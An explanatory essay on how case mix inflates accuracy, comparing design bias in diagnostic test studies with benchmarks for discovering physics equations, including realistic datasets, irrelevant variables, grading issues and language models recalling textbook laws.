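Surveys of many tests need a single measure of accuracy that they can compare from one study to another. The usual choice is the diagnostic odds ratio, which Glas, Lijmer and colleagues (2003), in *The diagnostic odds ratio*, define as the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds of a positive result among people without it. In terms of sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp),

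diagnostic odds ratio = [Se / (1 − Se)] × [Sp / (1 − Sp)].

A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 × 9 = 81, and a test that cannot tell the sick from the healthy has a ratio of 1. The formula does not include the prevalence of the disease. But Glas and colleagues caution that the ratio is likely to vary with the severity of the cases, as every other measure of accuracy does.

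Researchers measure the effect of a flaw in study design with the relative diagnostic odds ratio, which is the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with the flaw divided by the ratio in studies of the same test without the flaw. A value of 1 means the flaw makes no difference, and a value above 1 means flawed studies make the test look better.

These ratios can be very large when a test is nearly perfect. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection*, a review of antibody tests for a disease spread by mosquitoes, compares case-control studies with studies closer to ordinary practice. For IgM, a type of antibody that appears early in an infection, sensitivity was 93.1% in the case-control studies and 83.2% in the others, and specificity was 99.3% and 96.1%. These figures give diagnostic odds ratios of about 1,900 and 120, so the relative ratio is nearly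 16. For the longer-lasting IgG antibodies, sensitivity hardly differed (95.0% and 94.3%), but specificity was 99.8% in the case-control studies and 94.6% in the others. The relative ratio is about 33, mainly because the false positive rate was 27 times as high in the other studies (5.4% compared with 0.2%).

### Two surveys of diagnostic studies

In *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) examined 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. The largest effect they reported was for studies that recruited sick people and a separate control group, whose diagnostic odds ratio was 3.0 times that of studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). The relative ratio was 2.2, the second largest, for studies that used different reference standards for positive and negative results, and only 1.3 for studies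 that interpreted the reference standard with knowledge of the test result. Only 15 of the 218 evaluations met all of the team's eight criteria for good design.

Suppose a case-control study finds that a test is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, but the true diagnostic odds ratio is 27, a third of the 81 that the study implies. If sensitivity and specificity are overstated equally, each is really about 84%. At a prevalence of 10%, this 6-point drop in each lowers the predictive value of a positive result from 50% to about 37%, so nearly two in three positive results are wrong, instead of one in two.

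The loss may not be split equally between sensitivity and specificity. If it is all in sensitivity, the true figures are 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the predictive value is 45%. If it is all in specificity, the true figures are 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity, and the predictive value is 29%. A doctor who knows only the relative ratio can't tell which case applies.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of studies of the same test), none of which Lijmer and colleagues had used. They also separated two kinds of case-control study. Those that compared severe cases with healthy controls had a relative ratio of 4.9, while those that avoided these extremes had a ratio of 1.1. On the face of it, this is what we would expect from spectrum bias, because the inflation comes from recruiting extreme cases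 rather than from recruiting cases and controls separately.

The estimate of 4.9 comes from only five studies in two meta-analyses, and its confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3. The data are therefore compatible with no inflation, or even with a small effect in the opposite direction. The overestimate was severe in the meta-analysis of a blood test for certain bacterial infections, but much smaller in the meta-analysis of a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The interval for the other case-control studies, 0.4 to 3.4, includes the value of 3.0 from the earlier survey.

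The next table shows what these ratios would mean for a test that a study found to be 90% sensitive and 90% specific, again dividing the loss or gain equally.

| Relative diagnostic odds ratio | Sensitivity and specificity in practice | Predictive value at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (patients not enrolled consecutively, Rutjes and colleagues) | 88% | 45% |
| 3.0 (separate cases and controls, Lijmer and colleagues) | 84% | 37% |
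| 4.9 (severe cases and healthy controls, Rutjes and colleagues) | 80% | 31% |
| 0.6 (lower limit for the 4.9) | 92% | 56% |
| 37.3 (upper limit for the 4.9) | 60% | 14% |

The figure of 1.5 for non-consecutive enrolment is much better supported, with 173 studies and an interval of 1.0 to 2.1. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that researchers who do not enrol every eligible patient may leave out the more complicated ones, particularly when a test is new. The effect is modest, but more than a third of the studies had this flaw, while about 1% compared severe cases with healthy controls.

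They also analyzed 85 studies in which researchers had deliberately excluded patients with features likely to cause a wrong result, such as a second illness. If leaving out difficult patients generally inflates accuracy, these studies should have had higher odds ratios, but their relative odds ratio was 0.9, with an interval of 0.6 to 1.3. That rules out a large average effect, though perhaps not an important effect for particular tests.

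Studies that enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had a relative ratio of 0.5, so they made tests look worse than studies that enrolled patients by their symptoms. Rutjes and colleagues speculate that doctors may send patients who almost certainly have a disease straight to further investigation or treatment, and may never refer those who almost certainly don't have it. This would be spectrum bias in reverse, because the study would lack clear cases of both kinds and have a larger share of unclear cases than the population people want to draw conclusions about.

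Both surveys compare different studies, so they can't isolate the effect of case mix as cleanly as the antibody experiment did. A study that recruits extreme cases may also have other faults, and statistical adjustment helps only with those the researchers reported. Many studies left out basic details. However, the surveys cover far more diseases and tests, and the antibody experiment alone could not show that the problem extends beyond coronavirus.

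Individual reviews sometimes find no inflation. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a review of a genetic test for tuberculosis of the spine, leaving out four studies with obvious control groups did not materially change the overall accuracy. But the remaining five studies had a pooled sensitivity of 80%, with an interval of 59% to 92%, so a 10-point bias like the one in the antibody tests could easily go unnoticed.

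### When sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions

Leeflang and colleagues examined 23 meta-analyses, comparing each test's accuracy in studies where the disease was rare with its accuracy in studies where the disease was common. According to Murad and colleagues' summary, specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, sensitivity followed no consistent pattern, and some of the changes reached 40 percentage points. The differences were statistically significant in only 8 of the 23 meta-analyses.

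In the much larger survey by Murad and colleagues, sensitivity did rise with prevalence. The odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies where the disease was most common as in the quarter where it was rarest, but the odds of correctly ruling out disease in a healthy person were only 0.47 times as high. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.7, so the diagnostic odds ratio was lower in the populations with more disease, even though the tests detected a larger share of sick people. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews the survey drew on explicitly discussed spectrum effects as a possible influence on accuracy.

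The odds ratio can hide large differences in sensitivity and specificity, as it does in one of the meta-analyses that Leeflang and colleagues used, on CT scans for blood clots in the lung. In the study with the lowest prevalence, where 25% of patients had a clot, the estimated sensitivity was 69% and the specificity was 97%. In the study with the highest prevalence, 82%, the estimates were 98% and 58%. Differences in case mix could explain both changes, though radiologists who expected to find clots may also have called more of the doubtful scans positive.

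The diagnostic odds ratio is about 72 in the first case and 68 in the second, so a survey that used only this measure would find almost no difference. Rutjes and colleagues warn of this weakness in their own method. The difference is large for a patient, though. If the chance of a clot before the scan is 50%, a positive result raises it to 96% with the first pair of figures but only to 70% with the second.

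## Textbook physics equations resampled at realistic values

Researchers in equation discovery ran an experiment somewhat like the one on antibody tests. They took 120 physics laws that some discovery methods could already recover well, generated new data for them with realistic values, and then added columns of irrelevant measurements. Recovery rates fell after each step, but only the second step changed a single factor.

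### AI Feynman and its 100 equations

Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, collected 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a university course. They favoured the most complex equations and left out any with derivatives or integrals. For each equation they generated a table of 100,000 rows, with a column for each variable and one for the result. They drew the variables' values at random between 1 and 5, adjusting the range slightly where it would have caused an impossible operation, such as division by zero.

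The program AI Feynman exploits features that physical laws tend to have. It first uses the units of measurement, which often let it merge several variables into one. Next it tries polynomials, and then all possible formulas in order of length. If none fits, it trains a neural network on the data and uses it to look for ways to simplify the problem. For example, if adding the same amount to two variables leaves the result unchanged, only the difference between them matters, so the program can replace both with a single variable. It then starts again on the smaller problem.

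AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations, while Eureqa, a commercial program based on genetic programming, recovered 71. Udrescu and Tegmark acknowledge that the 100 equations were in effect a training set, because they had adjusted their program to do well on them. They therefore tested the finished program on 20 more equations, chosen from more advanced textbooks for being famous and complicated. AI Feynman recovered 90% of these and Eureqa 15%.

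Eureqa's drop from 71% to 15% is a spectrum effect, because the laws got harder while the program and the way of generating data stayed the same. AI Feynman's 90% on the extra equations suggests that tuning was not the main reason for its perfect score on the original 100. But the data for the extra equations were just as favourable, with no noise, no unneeded columns, and most values again between 1 and 5. For most of the original 100 equations, AI Feynman needed only 10 rows of such data.

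The program did worse on formulas that other researchers had made up by combining functions more or less arbitrarily, recovering 66.7% of them. Udrescu and Tegmark say this is because the formulas lack symmetry and other features that the program looks for. Textbook laws are thus especially clear cases for AI Feynman, much as tumours that release a lot of antigen were for the cancer test.

The program failed on two of the advanced equations, including the formula for the power that two orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves. The formula contains a fifth power, which goes from 1 to 3,125 as its variable goes from 1 to 5. The neural network could not approximate such varied data closely enough for the program to detect that the formula splits into two simpler factors. Udrescu and Tegmark suggested temporarily limiting the range of the variables. That may well work, but the need for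 it shows that the program's success depended on the range.

### What is wrong with values between 1 and 5

Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022) checked each of the Feynman equations in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* and found that the data seldom resembled what a physicist would measure. For example, the speed of light had a different value in every row.

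Treating constants as variables changes what a program has to find. The electric field at a distance r from a charge q is q / (4πεr²), where ε is a constant of nature, about 8.85 × 10⁻¹². In the original data, ε has its own column of numbers between 1 and 5, so the program only has to work out how three columns combine. With ε fixed at its real value, the law becomes 8.99 × 10⁹ × q / r², so the program has only two columns to combine but must also find a very large constant.

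The convenient range of 1 to 5 also turned some different laws into the same problem. Friction is a coefficient multiplied by the force pressing two surfaces together, and the force on an electric charge is the charge multiplied by the electric field. With all four quantities between 1 and 5, both problems amount to multiplying two columns of numbers. Matsubara and colleagues found that about a quarter of the problems had at least one such duplicate. Short formulas are the most likely to coincide, so the duplicates probably gave extra weight to easy cases. Realistic ranges separate the two force problems only superficially, because each force is still a product of two numbers.

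Matsubara and colleagues also argue that a narrow range can hide the difference between a law and a cruder approximation, such as between Einstein's and Galileo's rules for comparing moving observers. But realistic values can hide such differences too. One of the advanced equations gives the frequency of a wave for a moving observer:

ω₀ = ω × √(1 − v²/c²) / [1 + (v/c) × cos θ]

Here ω is the original frequency, v the speed, c the speed of light and θ an angle. If v is 2 and c is 4, the square root lowers the frequency by 13%, which is easy to detect. In the rebuilt data, v lies between 100 and 10,000 kilometres per second and c has its true value, so the square root lowers the frequency by at most 0.06%.

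A program can still detect such a small effect because the data contain no noise, but R², a popular measure of fit, would not reveal it. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for, and benchmarks often count a formula as accurate if its R² is above 0.999. On the rebuilt data, the formula ω₀ = ω, which assumes that motion has no effect, would have an R² of about 0.9999.

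### The rebuilt datasets

Matsubara and colleagues set the constants in all 120 equations to their real values and chose ranges for the variables to suit a typical experiment. Most variables now span two orders of magnitude, with small and large values equally represented. *KAN-SR* (2025), a paper on a newer discovery method, notes that ranges spanning many orders of magnitude make the search much harder.

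Matsubara and colleagues sorted the problems into 30 easy, 40 medium and 50 hard ones, by the number of operations in the formula and the width of the sampling ranges. Because the ranges count, even a very short law can be in the medium set, such as the one that gives a photon's energy as a constant multiplied by its frequency. The sorting did not depend on how well any program did, so a low recovery rate on the hard set is a real finding rather than true by definition.

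Matsubara and colleagues also made a second version of every dataset, in which they added irrelevant variables by inserting one to three columns of random numbers at random positions. Someone investigating friction without knowing the law might similarly record the area of contact and the object's speed, and would have to discover that neither matters.

The researchers ran eight methods on both versions. PySR, AFP, AFP-FE and gplearn use genetic programming. DSR trains a neural network by trial and error to write formulas, and uDSR combines this with several other techniques. E2E is a neural network, trained beforehand on artificial examples, that proposes a complete formula for a new table of data. The researchers left out chatbots because their training data might contain the laws. The last two columns of the table below combine the three sets.

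| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | All 120 | All 120, with irrelevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 60% | 30% | 4% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| uDSR | 50% | 17.5% | 4% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| DSR | 46.7% | 10% | 2% | 15.8% | 3.3% |
| AI Feynman | 30% | 2.5% | 2% | 9.2% | 0% |
| AFP-FE | 23.3% | 2.5% | 0% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| AFP | 20% | 2.5% | 0% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| gplearn | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
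| E2E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PySR's score of 26.7% depends heavily on the case mix. If 60% of the problems had been easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, it would have scored about 45%. For users whose problems resemble the hard set, the expected score is closer to 4%.

### The effect of irrelevant variables

With irrelevant variables added, PySR's recovery rate fell to 20% on the easy set, 5% on the medium set and zero on the hard set, and it recovered 8 laws overall instead of 32. The laws, realistic ranges, computing time limits and grading method were the same in both versions, so the added variables are the obvious cause. The overall loss of 20 percentage points is about twice the largest gain that Einhauser and colleagues measured when they removed unclear blood samples. But those samples were real, whereas the size of PySR's loss depends on what kind of irrelevant variables Matsubara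 and colleagues chose to add.

Seven of the eight methods recovered the friction law from its two relevant columns, but only PySR, AFP and AFP-FE did when the data also included one irrelevant column. AI Feynman returned almost the right product plus 0.159 times the irrelevant variable. DSR returned the right product multiplied by an exponential and a cosine, both containing that variable.

Predictive accuracy can hide a drop in recovery. When the irrelevant variables were added to the easy set, the share of problems on which DSR's formula had an R² above 0.999 rose from 63.3% to 76.7%, but its recovery rate fell from 46.7% to 10%. With these variables added, nearly half of its accurate formulas contained at least one of them.

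Matsubara and colleagues chose the scale of each irrelevant column at random from 10⁻³² to 10³², so a table could contain ordinary distances next to numbers like 10²⁵. This made the irrelevant variables harder to handle than real ones. A scientist would rescale such a column before doing anything else. However, the variables were easier to rule out because they had no connection with the others, while irrelevant measurements in real data are often correlated with relevant ones.

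Extreme numbers could cause trouble even without irrelevant variables. Matsubara and colleagues ran PySR with 32-bit numbers, which cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In the rebuilt gravitational-wave problem, each mass is around 10²⁴ kilograms, so the product of the two masses is already too large. A physicist would avoid this by expressing the masses as multiples of the Earth's mass. Some of the hard cases may therefore be harder than they would be in real use, and so make the method look worse than it is.

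### Comparison with scores on the original data

Measuring the effect of the realistic values requires scores for the same methods on the original data. SRBench, a benchmark that La Cava and colleagues published in 2021, provides them for five of the eight methods. It includes the original Feynman tables and counts a formula as correct if it differs from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor. Matsubara and colleagues list its scores beside their own in an appendix.

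| Method | Original data (SRBench) | Rebuilt data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman | 53.0% | 9.2% | 44 points |
| AFP-FE | 26.1% | 6.7% | 19 points |
| AFP | 20.4% | 5.8% | 15 points |
| gplearn | 15.7% | 1.7% | 14 points |
| DSR | 19.1% | 15.8% | 3 points |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance for four of the methods, but could easily be due to chance for DSR. Under the spectrum bias hypothesis all five should have done worse, so DSR is a partial exception. DSR then lost most of its remaining successes when the tables contained irrelevant variables, so a method that is insensitive to one kind of difficulty can evidently be very sensitive to another.

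These differences are less trustworthy than the effect of irrelevant variables because two teams produced the scores. Matsubara and colleagues ran the methods on their own computers, allowed each one 24 hours per problem and up to 100 runs with different settings, and may have used different versions of the programs from the other team. An outdated AI Feynman probably doesn't explain the differences, because Matsubara and colleagues cite the later version, which *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes as typically far more robust to noise and bad data. They also picked the five methods with the highest recovery rates in SRBench. Top performers have usually been a little lucky and tend to do slightly worse the next time, but luck can't explain a loss of 44 points.

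AI Feynman's results show how much the set-up can matter. Its developers reported that it recovered all 100 basic equations, but it recovered 53% in SRBench on essentially the same data. The developers had tuned the program on these equations and supplied the units of every variable. The units alone don't explain the gap, since the program still recovered 93% when the developers switched off the part that uses them.

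Realistic values could still plausibly hurt AI Feynman more than the others, because its original version could fit a constant that multiplied or was added to a whole formula, but not one inside it. When the speed of light is a variable, the program can combine it with another speed and look for √(1 − v²/c²), but when it is a fixed number, the program has to find √(1 − 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁷ × v²), with a constant that it cannot fit directly. Its neural network also has to handle values that vary much more widely, which had already made it fail on gravitational waves. Realistic values may well account for a good part of the 44 points, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the set-up.

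### How much depends on the grading

A recovery rate can also be low because the grader rejected correct answers. SRBench and Matsubara et al. both used SymPy, a computer algebra program, to decide whether two formulas are equivalent. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (Martinek, 2025) gives examples from the rebuilt problems in which SymPy misses a match. In one, the original formula contains a² − b² and the answer contains (a − b)(a + b). In another, the original contains e^(−x²/2) and the answer contains 0.60653^(x²), which is equal apart from rounding.

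Martinek compiled a list of acceptable forms for each law, counting an equivalent formula as correct if it is at most 20% longer than the standard one. By this criterion, SymbolicRegression.jl, the software behind PySR, recovered 44.7% of the laws, compared with the 26.7% that Matsubara and colleagues had reported. Another program, TiSR, recovered 69.4%.

| Problems | PySR, 2022 study | Same software, Martinek | TiSR, Martinek |
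|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Medium | 30% | 46.0% | 78.0% |
| Hard | 4% | 17.4% | 42.6% |

Grading explains only part of the 18-point rise. Martinek let PySR use square roots, powers and the hyperbolic tangent, which Matsubara and colleagues had not. Many of the laws contain a square root, so this alone could have made a considerable difference. He also left out three problems on which SymPy kept failing, and set the maximum length of a formula at 50% above the length of the true one. A scientist looking for an unknown law could not set that limit, because it depends on knowing roughly how long the answer is. Martinek accepts that it introduces some bias. He allowed only 30 minutes per run, so extra computing time does not explain the improvement.

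Kahlmeyer and colleagues found less reason to worry about SymPy. They rewrote the original Feynman formulas in equivalent ways, made other versions that were not equivalent, and checked them all with SymPy and by comparing values at 1,000 random points. Both methods classified every pair correctly. But they had also used SymPy for the rewriting, so it may have been especially good at recognising the results. The original formulas also lack the awkward constants in Martinek's examples.

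According to Matsubara and colleagues, the SRBench code ignores coefficients smaller than 0.0001. This does no harm when every variable lies between 1 and 5. But Planck's constant is about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴, so the rule could remove the only term of a law that contains it, and the code might then reject a right answer or accept a wrong one.

Lenient grading could not reverse the drop in performance that irrelevant variables caused. About 65% of the formulas that PySR returned for tables with irrelevant variables contained at least one of them. None of these formulas had an R² above 0.999, so they were wrong rather than correct formulas written in an unusual form. The share of all 120 problems on which PySR exceeded that R², which doesn't depend on how a formula is written, fell from 47.5% to 9.2%.

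Matsubara and colleagues also proposed giving partial credit. Their score is the number of changes needed to turn the returned formula into the true one, divided by the size of the true formula. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means the formula has nothing worth keeping. They asked 23 scientists, engineers and doctoral students to rate how close various formulas were to the true law. The ratings agreed moderately well with this score (a correlation of −0.42, negative because a low score is good) and not at all with R². On the easy set, irrelevant variables worsened PySR's average score from 0.27 to 0.42, though some of its formulas were still close to the true ones.

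### A secret test set

The Feynman equations have been public for years, and developers can tune their programs on them, as Udrescu and Tegmark did. ERBench, the 2026 benchmark by Kahlmeyer and colleagues, therefore has a secret set of 1,000 formulas. Developers download the data, run their programs and submit the formulas they find. The website shuffles the problems, rows and columns for every request and returns only overall scores, so developers can't work out the secret formulas by submitting guesses repeatedly.

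PySR recovered 29% of the secret formulas, gplearn recovered 5%, and DSR, E2E and another genetic program called Operon recovered almost none. Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran every program with its default settings, so tuning might have improved the results. In a separate test on 40 of the original Feynman equations, PySR had recovered between 96.5% and 100%, depending on the number of data points. Secrecy may not explain all of the gap, because the 40 equations were a selection and the secret formulas also differ from them in other ways.

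The artificial formulas may even be harder than real laws. Kahlmeyer and colleagues generated them by computer and have not revealed how, but for the artificial formulas in their public collection they discarded any that ordinary linear regression could fit almost perfectly. According to *EditSR* (2026), the second version of SRBench also removed such problems from one part of the benchmark, to avoid skewing it towards trivial ones. This is reasonable for ranking programs. But some real laws are linear, and a test set without easy cases will underestimate how often a method succeeds in practice, just as a medical test can look worse than it is when evaluated in a referral clinic. AI Feynman's 66.7% on arbitrary formulas is another reason to suspect that artificial problems are harder than natural ones of similar length.

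ERBench is more useful for finding out what makes a case unclear. Formula length has the largest effect. On the original Feynman equations, PySR recovers nearly all formulas with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13. Its recovery rate also falls with more noise and rises with more data points. The rate is up to about 10% higher when the values are spread evenly over their range than when they come from a more varied mixture of distributions.

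Programs trained beforehand on artificial examples can fail to recover even a simple formula when the range of the data changes. Kahlmeyer and colleagues gave three such programs data from y = x². The programs could recover the formula from values of x like those in their training examples, but recovery dropped sharply when the values shifted away from that range.

### The newest scores on the rebuilt equations

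*MOSAIC-SR* (Zheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) achieves the highest recovery rates on the hard problems with irrelevant variables. Its neural network proposes outlines of formulas without specifying which variable goes where. Starting from 24 of the most promising candidates, the method then searches for the right variables, fits the constants and repairs mistakes. For each constant, it tries starting values across many orders of magnitude, which addresses one of the main difficulties that the realistic data introduced.

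MOSAIC-SR recovered 84.7% of the easy laws, 55.0% of the medium ones and 34.8% of the hard ones. With irrelevant variables included, it recovered 74.0%, 54.5% and 31.2%. Zheng and colleagues also ran 14 other methods on both versions, with an hour per problem and five repetitions. The next table combines the easy, medium and hard sets for some of the methods.

| Method | All 120 | With irrelevant variables | Difference |
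|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC-SR | 54.0% | 49.7% | 4 points |
| SR4MDL | 39.0% | 16.7% | 22 points |
| TPSR | 34.8% | 27.2% | 8 points |
| GP-GOMEA | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9 points |
| DGSR | 13.0% | 1.3% | 12 points |
| Operon | 5.3% | 5.3% | none |

Of the 14 other methods, 11 recovered fewer laws when the tables contained irrelevant variables. Operon did equally badly on both versions, and two methods recovered nothing on either. A different team using different programs has therefore confirmed the earlier result, although both teams used the same tables. The size of the bias depends on the method. Scores on tables without irrelevant variables overstate SR4MDL's performance on messier data by 22 points but are nearly right for MOSAIC-SR. The ranking also changes, with SR4MDL ahead of TPSR on the clean tables and well behind it on the others.

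MOSAIC-SR may benefit from built-in assumptions about the kind of answer it should find. Before returning a formula, it sets very small constants to zero and replaces values close to well-known physical constants with the constants themselves. This suits textbook physics and should help with a strict grader, but it would be less useful for a law whose constants nobody has measured before.

Grading may also explain part of MOSAIC-SR's lead over PySR elsewhere. On the 12 simple made-up formulas in the Nguyen set, both programs predicted the data almost perfectly in 11 cases, but the grader credited MOSAIC-SR with recovering nine formulas and PySR with only one. The scores alone don't show whether PySR found close approximations that work only over a narrow range or correct formulas in forms that the grader didn't recognise.

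All the recovery rates on the rebuilt equations come from data without noise, and MOSAIC-SR relies on the absence of noise. If any of its candidate formulas have a relative squared error below 10⁻¹⁵, it returns the shortest of them. Even the correct law would not fit real measurements that closely, so the program would instead return the candidate with the smallest error. Zheng and colleagues do not report how well that works on noisy versions of these equations.

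Matsubara and colleagues tested five of the older methods on the easy set with added noise, using their partial-credit score. With only 0.1% noise, DSR's score worsened from 0.55 to 0.82 and AI Feynman's from 0.65 to 0.80. They warn that the rebuilt datasets could steer research towards methods that work well only without realistic noise. So these datasets probably still contain too many clear cases, despite their realistic ranges.

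## Language models tested on familiar and altered laws

The programs in the previous section had only numbers to work with. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also draw on the physics textbooks in their training data. This knowledge could help them guess the form of an unknown law, but it also lets them recall a famous one. To make recall harder, researchers have hidden the names of variables, rearranged known equations and invented new laws. Scores usually fall after these changes, partly because the models can no longer rely on memory and partly because the new problems are harder.

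### Recalling a law from the names of its variables

A language model usually receives a description of the problem along with the table of numbers. The original Feynman tables had no descriptions. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) supplied them in their benchmark, *LLM-SRBench*, because methods based on language models rely on scientific context.

One of their problems is to find the mass of an oscillating object from its average energy E, the driving frequency ω, the natural frequency ω₀ and the amplitude x. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, who are a different team from the one behind MOSAIC-SR, gave this description without any data to o4-mini, an OpenAI model. It wrote down the standard expression for the energy of an oscillator, averaged it over one cycle and solved for the mass:

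m = 4E / [x² × (ω² + ω₀²)]

The answer and the physics are correct, but this is no evidence that the model could find a law missing from the textbooks.

Signs of recall can also appear when a model is given data. Shojaee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, repeatedly propose formulas for 100 Feynman problems and for new problems of their own. On the Feynman problems, the error dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which they interpret as a sign of memorisation rather than gradual discovery. That is plausible, although a model would also solve a very easy problem quickly.

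Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ACES*, ran a more informative test with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In each of 100 rounds, they showed the model its best equation so far, along with that equation's error, and asked for new candidates. The model exactly recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations, or 26%. It also recovered 17 of the 63 systems in ODEBench, a collection of differential equations (equations for rates of change) drawn mostly from a textbook on nonlinear dynamics. When the researchers replaced every name in ODEBench with a label such as x₀ or x₁ and removed all other clues to the subject, the model recovered only 2 of the 63.

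The 31 Feynman equations don't prove recall by themselves, because the model had feedback on its errors and could have found some short formulas by trial and error. The ODEBench result is stronger evidence because the equations and measurements stayed the same, as the blood samples did in the antibody experiment. Removing the names eliminated at least 15 of the 17 successes.

However, variable names also give legitimate help. A scientist with a new dataset usually knows what the columns measure, and someone who knows that the data come from a pendulum will try a sine. Hiding the names removes this help as well as the clue to a textbook formula. For a new law about familiar quantities, Qwen's recovery rate would probably fall between the 3% it achieved without names and the 27% it achieved with them.

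Abhyankar and colleagues used the anonymous version to test their own method, in which the language model only suggests which operations to allow, such as sines or logarithms, and PySR builds the formulas. The method then collects new data from starting conditions where the candidate formulas disagree most. It recovered 71% of the component equations in ODEBench, compared with 19% for PySR on a fixed dataset. But most of the gain seems to have come from the extra data, since PySR recovered 62% without a language model when another algorithm chose the starting conditions. So whether a law is a clear case evidently depends a great deal on which measurements are available.

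### Rearranged and partly invented equations

Shojaee and colleagues wanted to keep the scientific context while making recall less useful. For the first part of their benchmark, they solved the Feynman equations for different variables. In the oscillator problem, for example, the textbook formula gives the energy, but the model has to find the mass. This produced 471 candidates. They dropped 53 that a computer algebra program could not solve and 307 that were much longer than the originals, leaving 111.

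For the second part, they had GPT-4o suggest terms that usually occur in a given kind of equation and terms that do not, then combined the two into 128 new equations in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. For example, an equation for the speed of a chemical reaction might contain the usual term proportional to the concentration A and an unfamiliar one such as sin(√A). Two experts checked that the equations were plausible.

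They tested three methods that let a language model propose formulas and improve them using data, with 1,000 model calls per problem. They also asked the models to guess the formula from the description alone. The percentages below for the partly invented equations combine the paper's separate results for the four sciences.

| | Rearranged equations | Partly invented equations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without data | 7.2% | about 2% |
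| Best method with data | 31.5% | about 14% |

LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini was the best method on both sets. The paper's headline figure for the partly invented equations, 28.1%, is the best score in materials science alone, which has 25 of the 128 problems.

A recovery rate can be corrected roughly for recall. Let r be the share of problems that a model solves without data and R the share that it solves with data. If it solves all of the former again when it has data, then among the problems it could not answer from memory, it solved

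(R − r) / (1 − r).

For the rearranged equations this gives (31.5 − 7.2) / (100 − 7.2), or 26%. Recall therefore inflated the score modestly, by about 5 points. The true inflation may be larger, because the models made only a few guesses per problem without data but had 1,000 calls with data. A model may also have learned the general form of a law without being able to reproduce it exactly, which would help only when it had data to check against.

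To limit recall, Shojaee and colleagues excluded every rearranged problem that Llama-3.1-8B could solve without data. But problems that a small model can guess are likely to be simple as well as familiar, so excluding them shifts the case mix towards hard problems and lowers the recovery rate. A diagnostic study would shift its case mix in a similar way if it excluded every patient whose disease a junior doctor could name from the medical history.

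The effect may be small, because the other two filters account for the entire reduction from 471 to 111 in the published tally. The exclusion was also imperfect, since Llama still solved 4 of the remaining 111 without data. Meanwhile, dropping 307 long formulas shifted the mix towards easy problems. It is therefore unclear whether 31.5% is higher or lower than the recovery rate on all rearrangements of textbook laws.

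### The gap at equal complexity

Shojaee and colleagues grouped the original and rearranged equations by the number of variables, constants and operations in each formula, and averaged the scores of all their methods. In every group, including the one with the shortest formulas, the methods recovered considerably fewer of the rearranged equations. Length therefore can't explain the gap, which the researchers attribute to the unfamiliar forms.

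The data may also account for some of the gap. The researchers made the new tables by swapping columns in the old ones, so the quantity that used to be the result became an input. In the oscillator problem, that input is the energy, which ranges from 0.5 to about 1,560 if the mass, the amplitude and both frequencies lie between 1 and 5. The energy also depends on the other columns, whereas the inputs in the original table varied independently. Wide ranges had already caused trouble for AI Feynman's neural network. PySR ignores names, so running it on both versions would show how much of the gap comes from the data. If it also did worse on the rearranged equations, loss of recall could not explain the whole gap.

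Rearranging a law no longer does much to keep models from recalling it. Zheng and colleagues gave five newer models the 111 descriptions without data.

| Model | Solved without data |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (original paper) | 7.2% |
| Nemotron-ultra-253b | 28.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30.6% |
| Qwen-3-next | 33.3% |
| o4-mini | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.1% |

Three of the five models solved more problems without data than the best method in the original paper solved with data. These models can recall the textbook law and do the algebra. If GPT-4.1 scored 50% on the same problems with data, the correction above would give it a success rate of only 23% on problems it could not answer from memory. How much recall inflates a score depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so researchers need to measure it again for each new model. For this reason, SciLaws, a benchmark of laws from research, comes with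 a recall audit.

### Altered laws in NewtonBench

Zheng and colleagues went further and changed the laws themselves. They started with 12 textbook laws, including those for gravity, springs, radioactive decay and the speed of sound. From each they made nine altered laws by changing an operation or an exponent, one or two changes at a time. The units of the constant in each law change to keep the equation consistent. This is one of the series for gravity:

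| Version | Force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r |
|---|---|
| Textbook | G × m₁ × m₂ / r² |
| Easy | G × m₁ × m₂ / r^1.5 |
| Medium | G × (m₁ × m₂)² / r^1.5 |
| Hard | G × (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5 |

The model chooses its own experiments in a simulation, over up to 10 rounds with up to 20 combinations of values in each. In the simplest setting, the simulation returns the output of the law directly. In the other two, the law is part of a simple or complex system, and the simulation returns only quantities that depend on the law's output. For the speed of sound, for instance, the simple system returns the time an echo takes to come back from a wall. The model has to calculate the speed from the distance and the time before it can study how speed depends on temperature. It is given the other equations it needs. The complex systems involve more steps.

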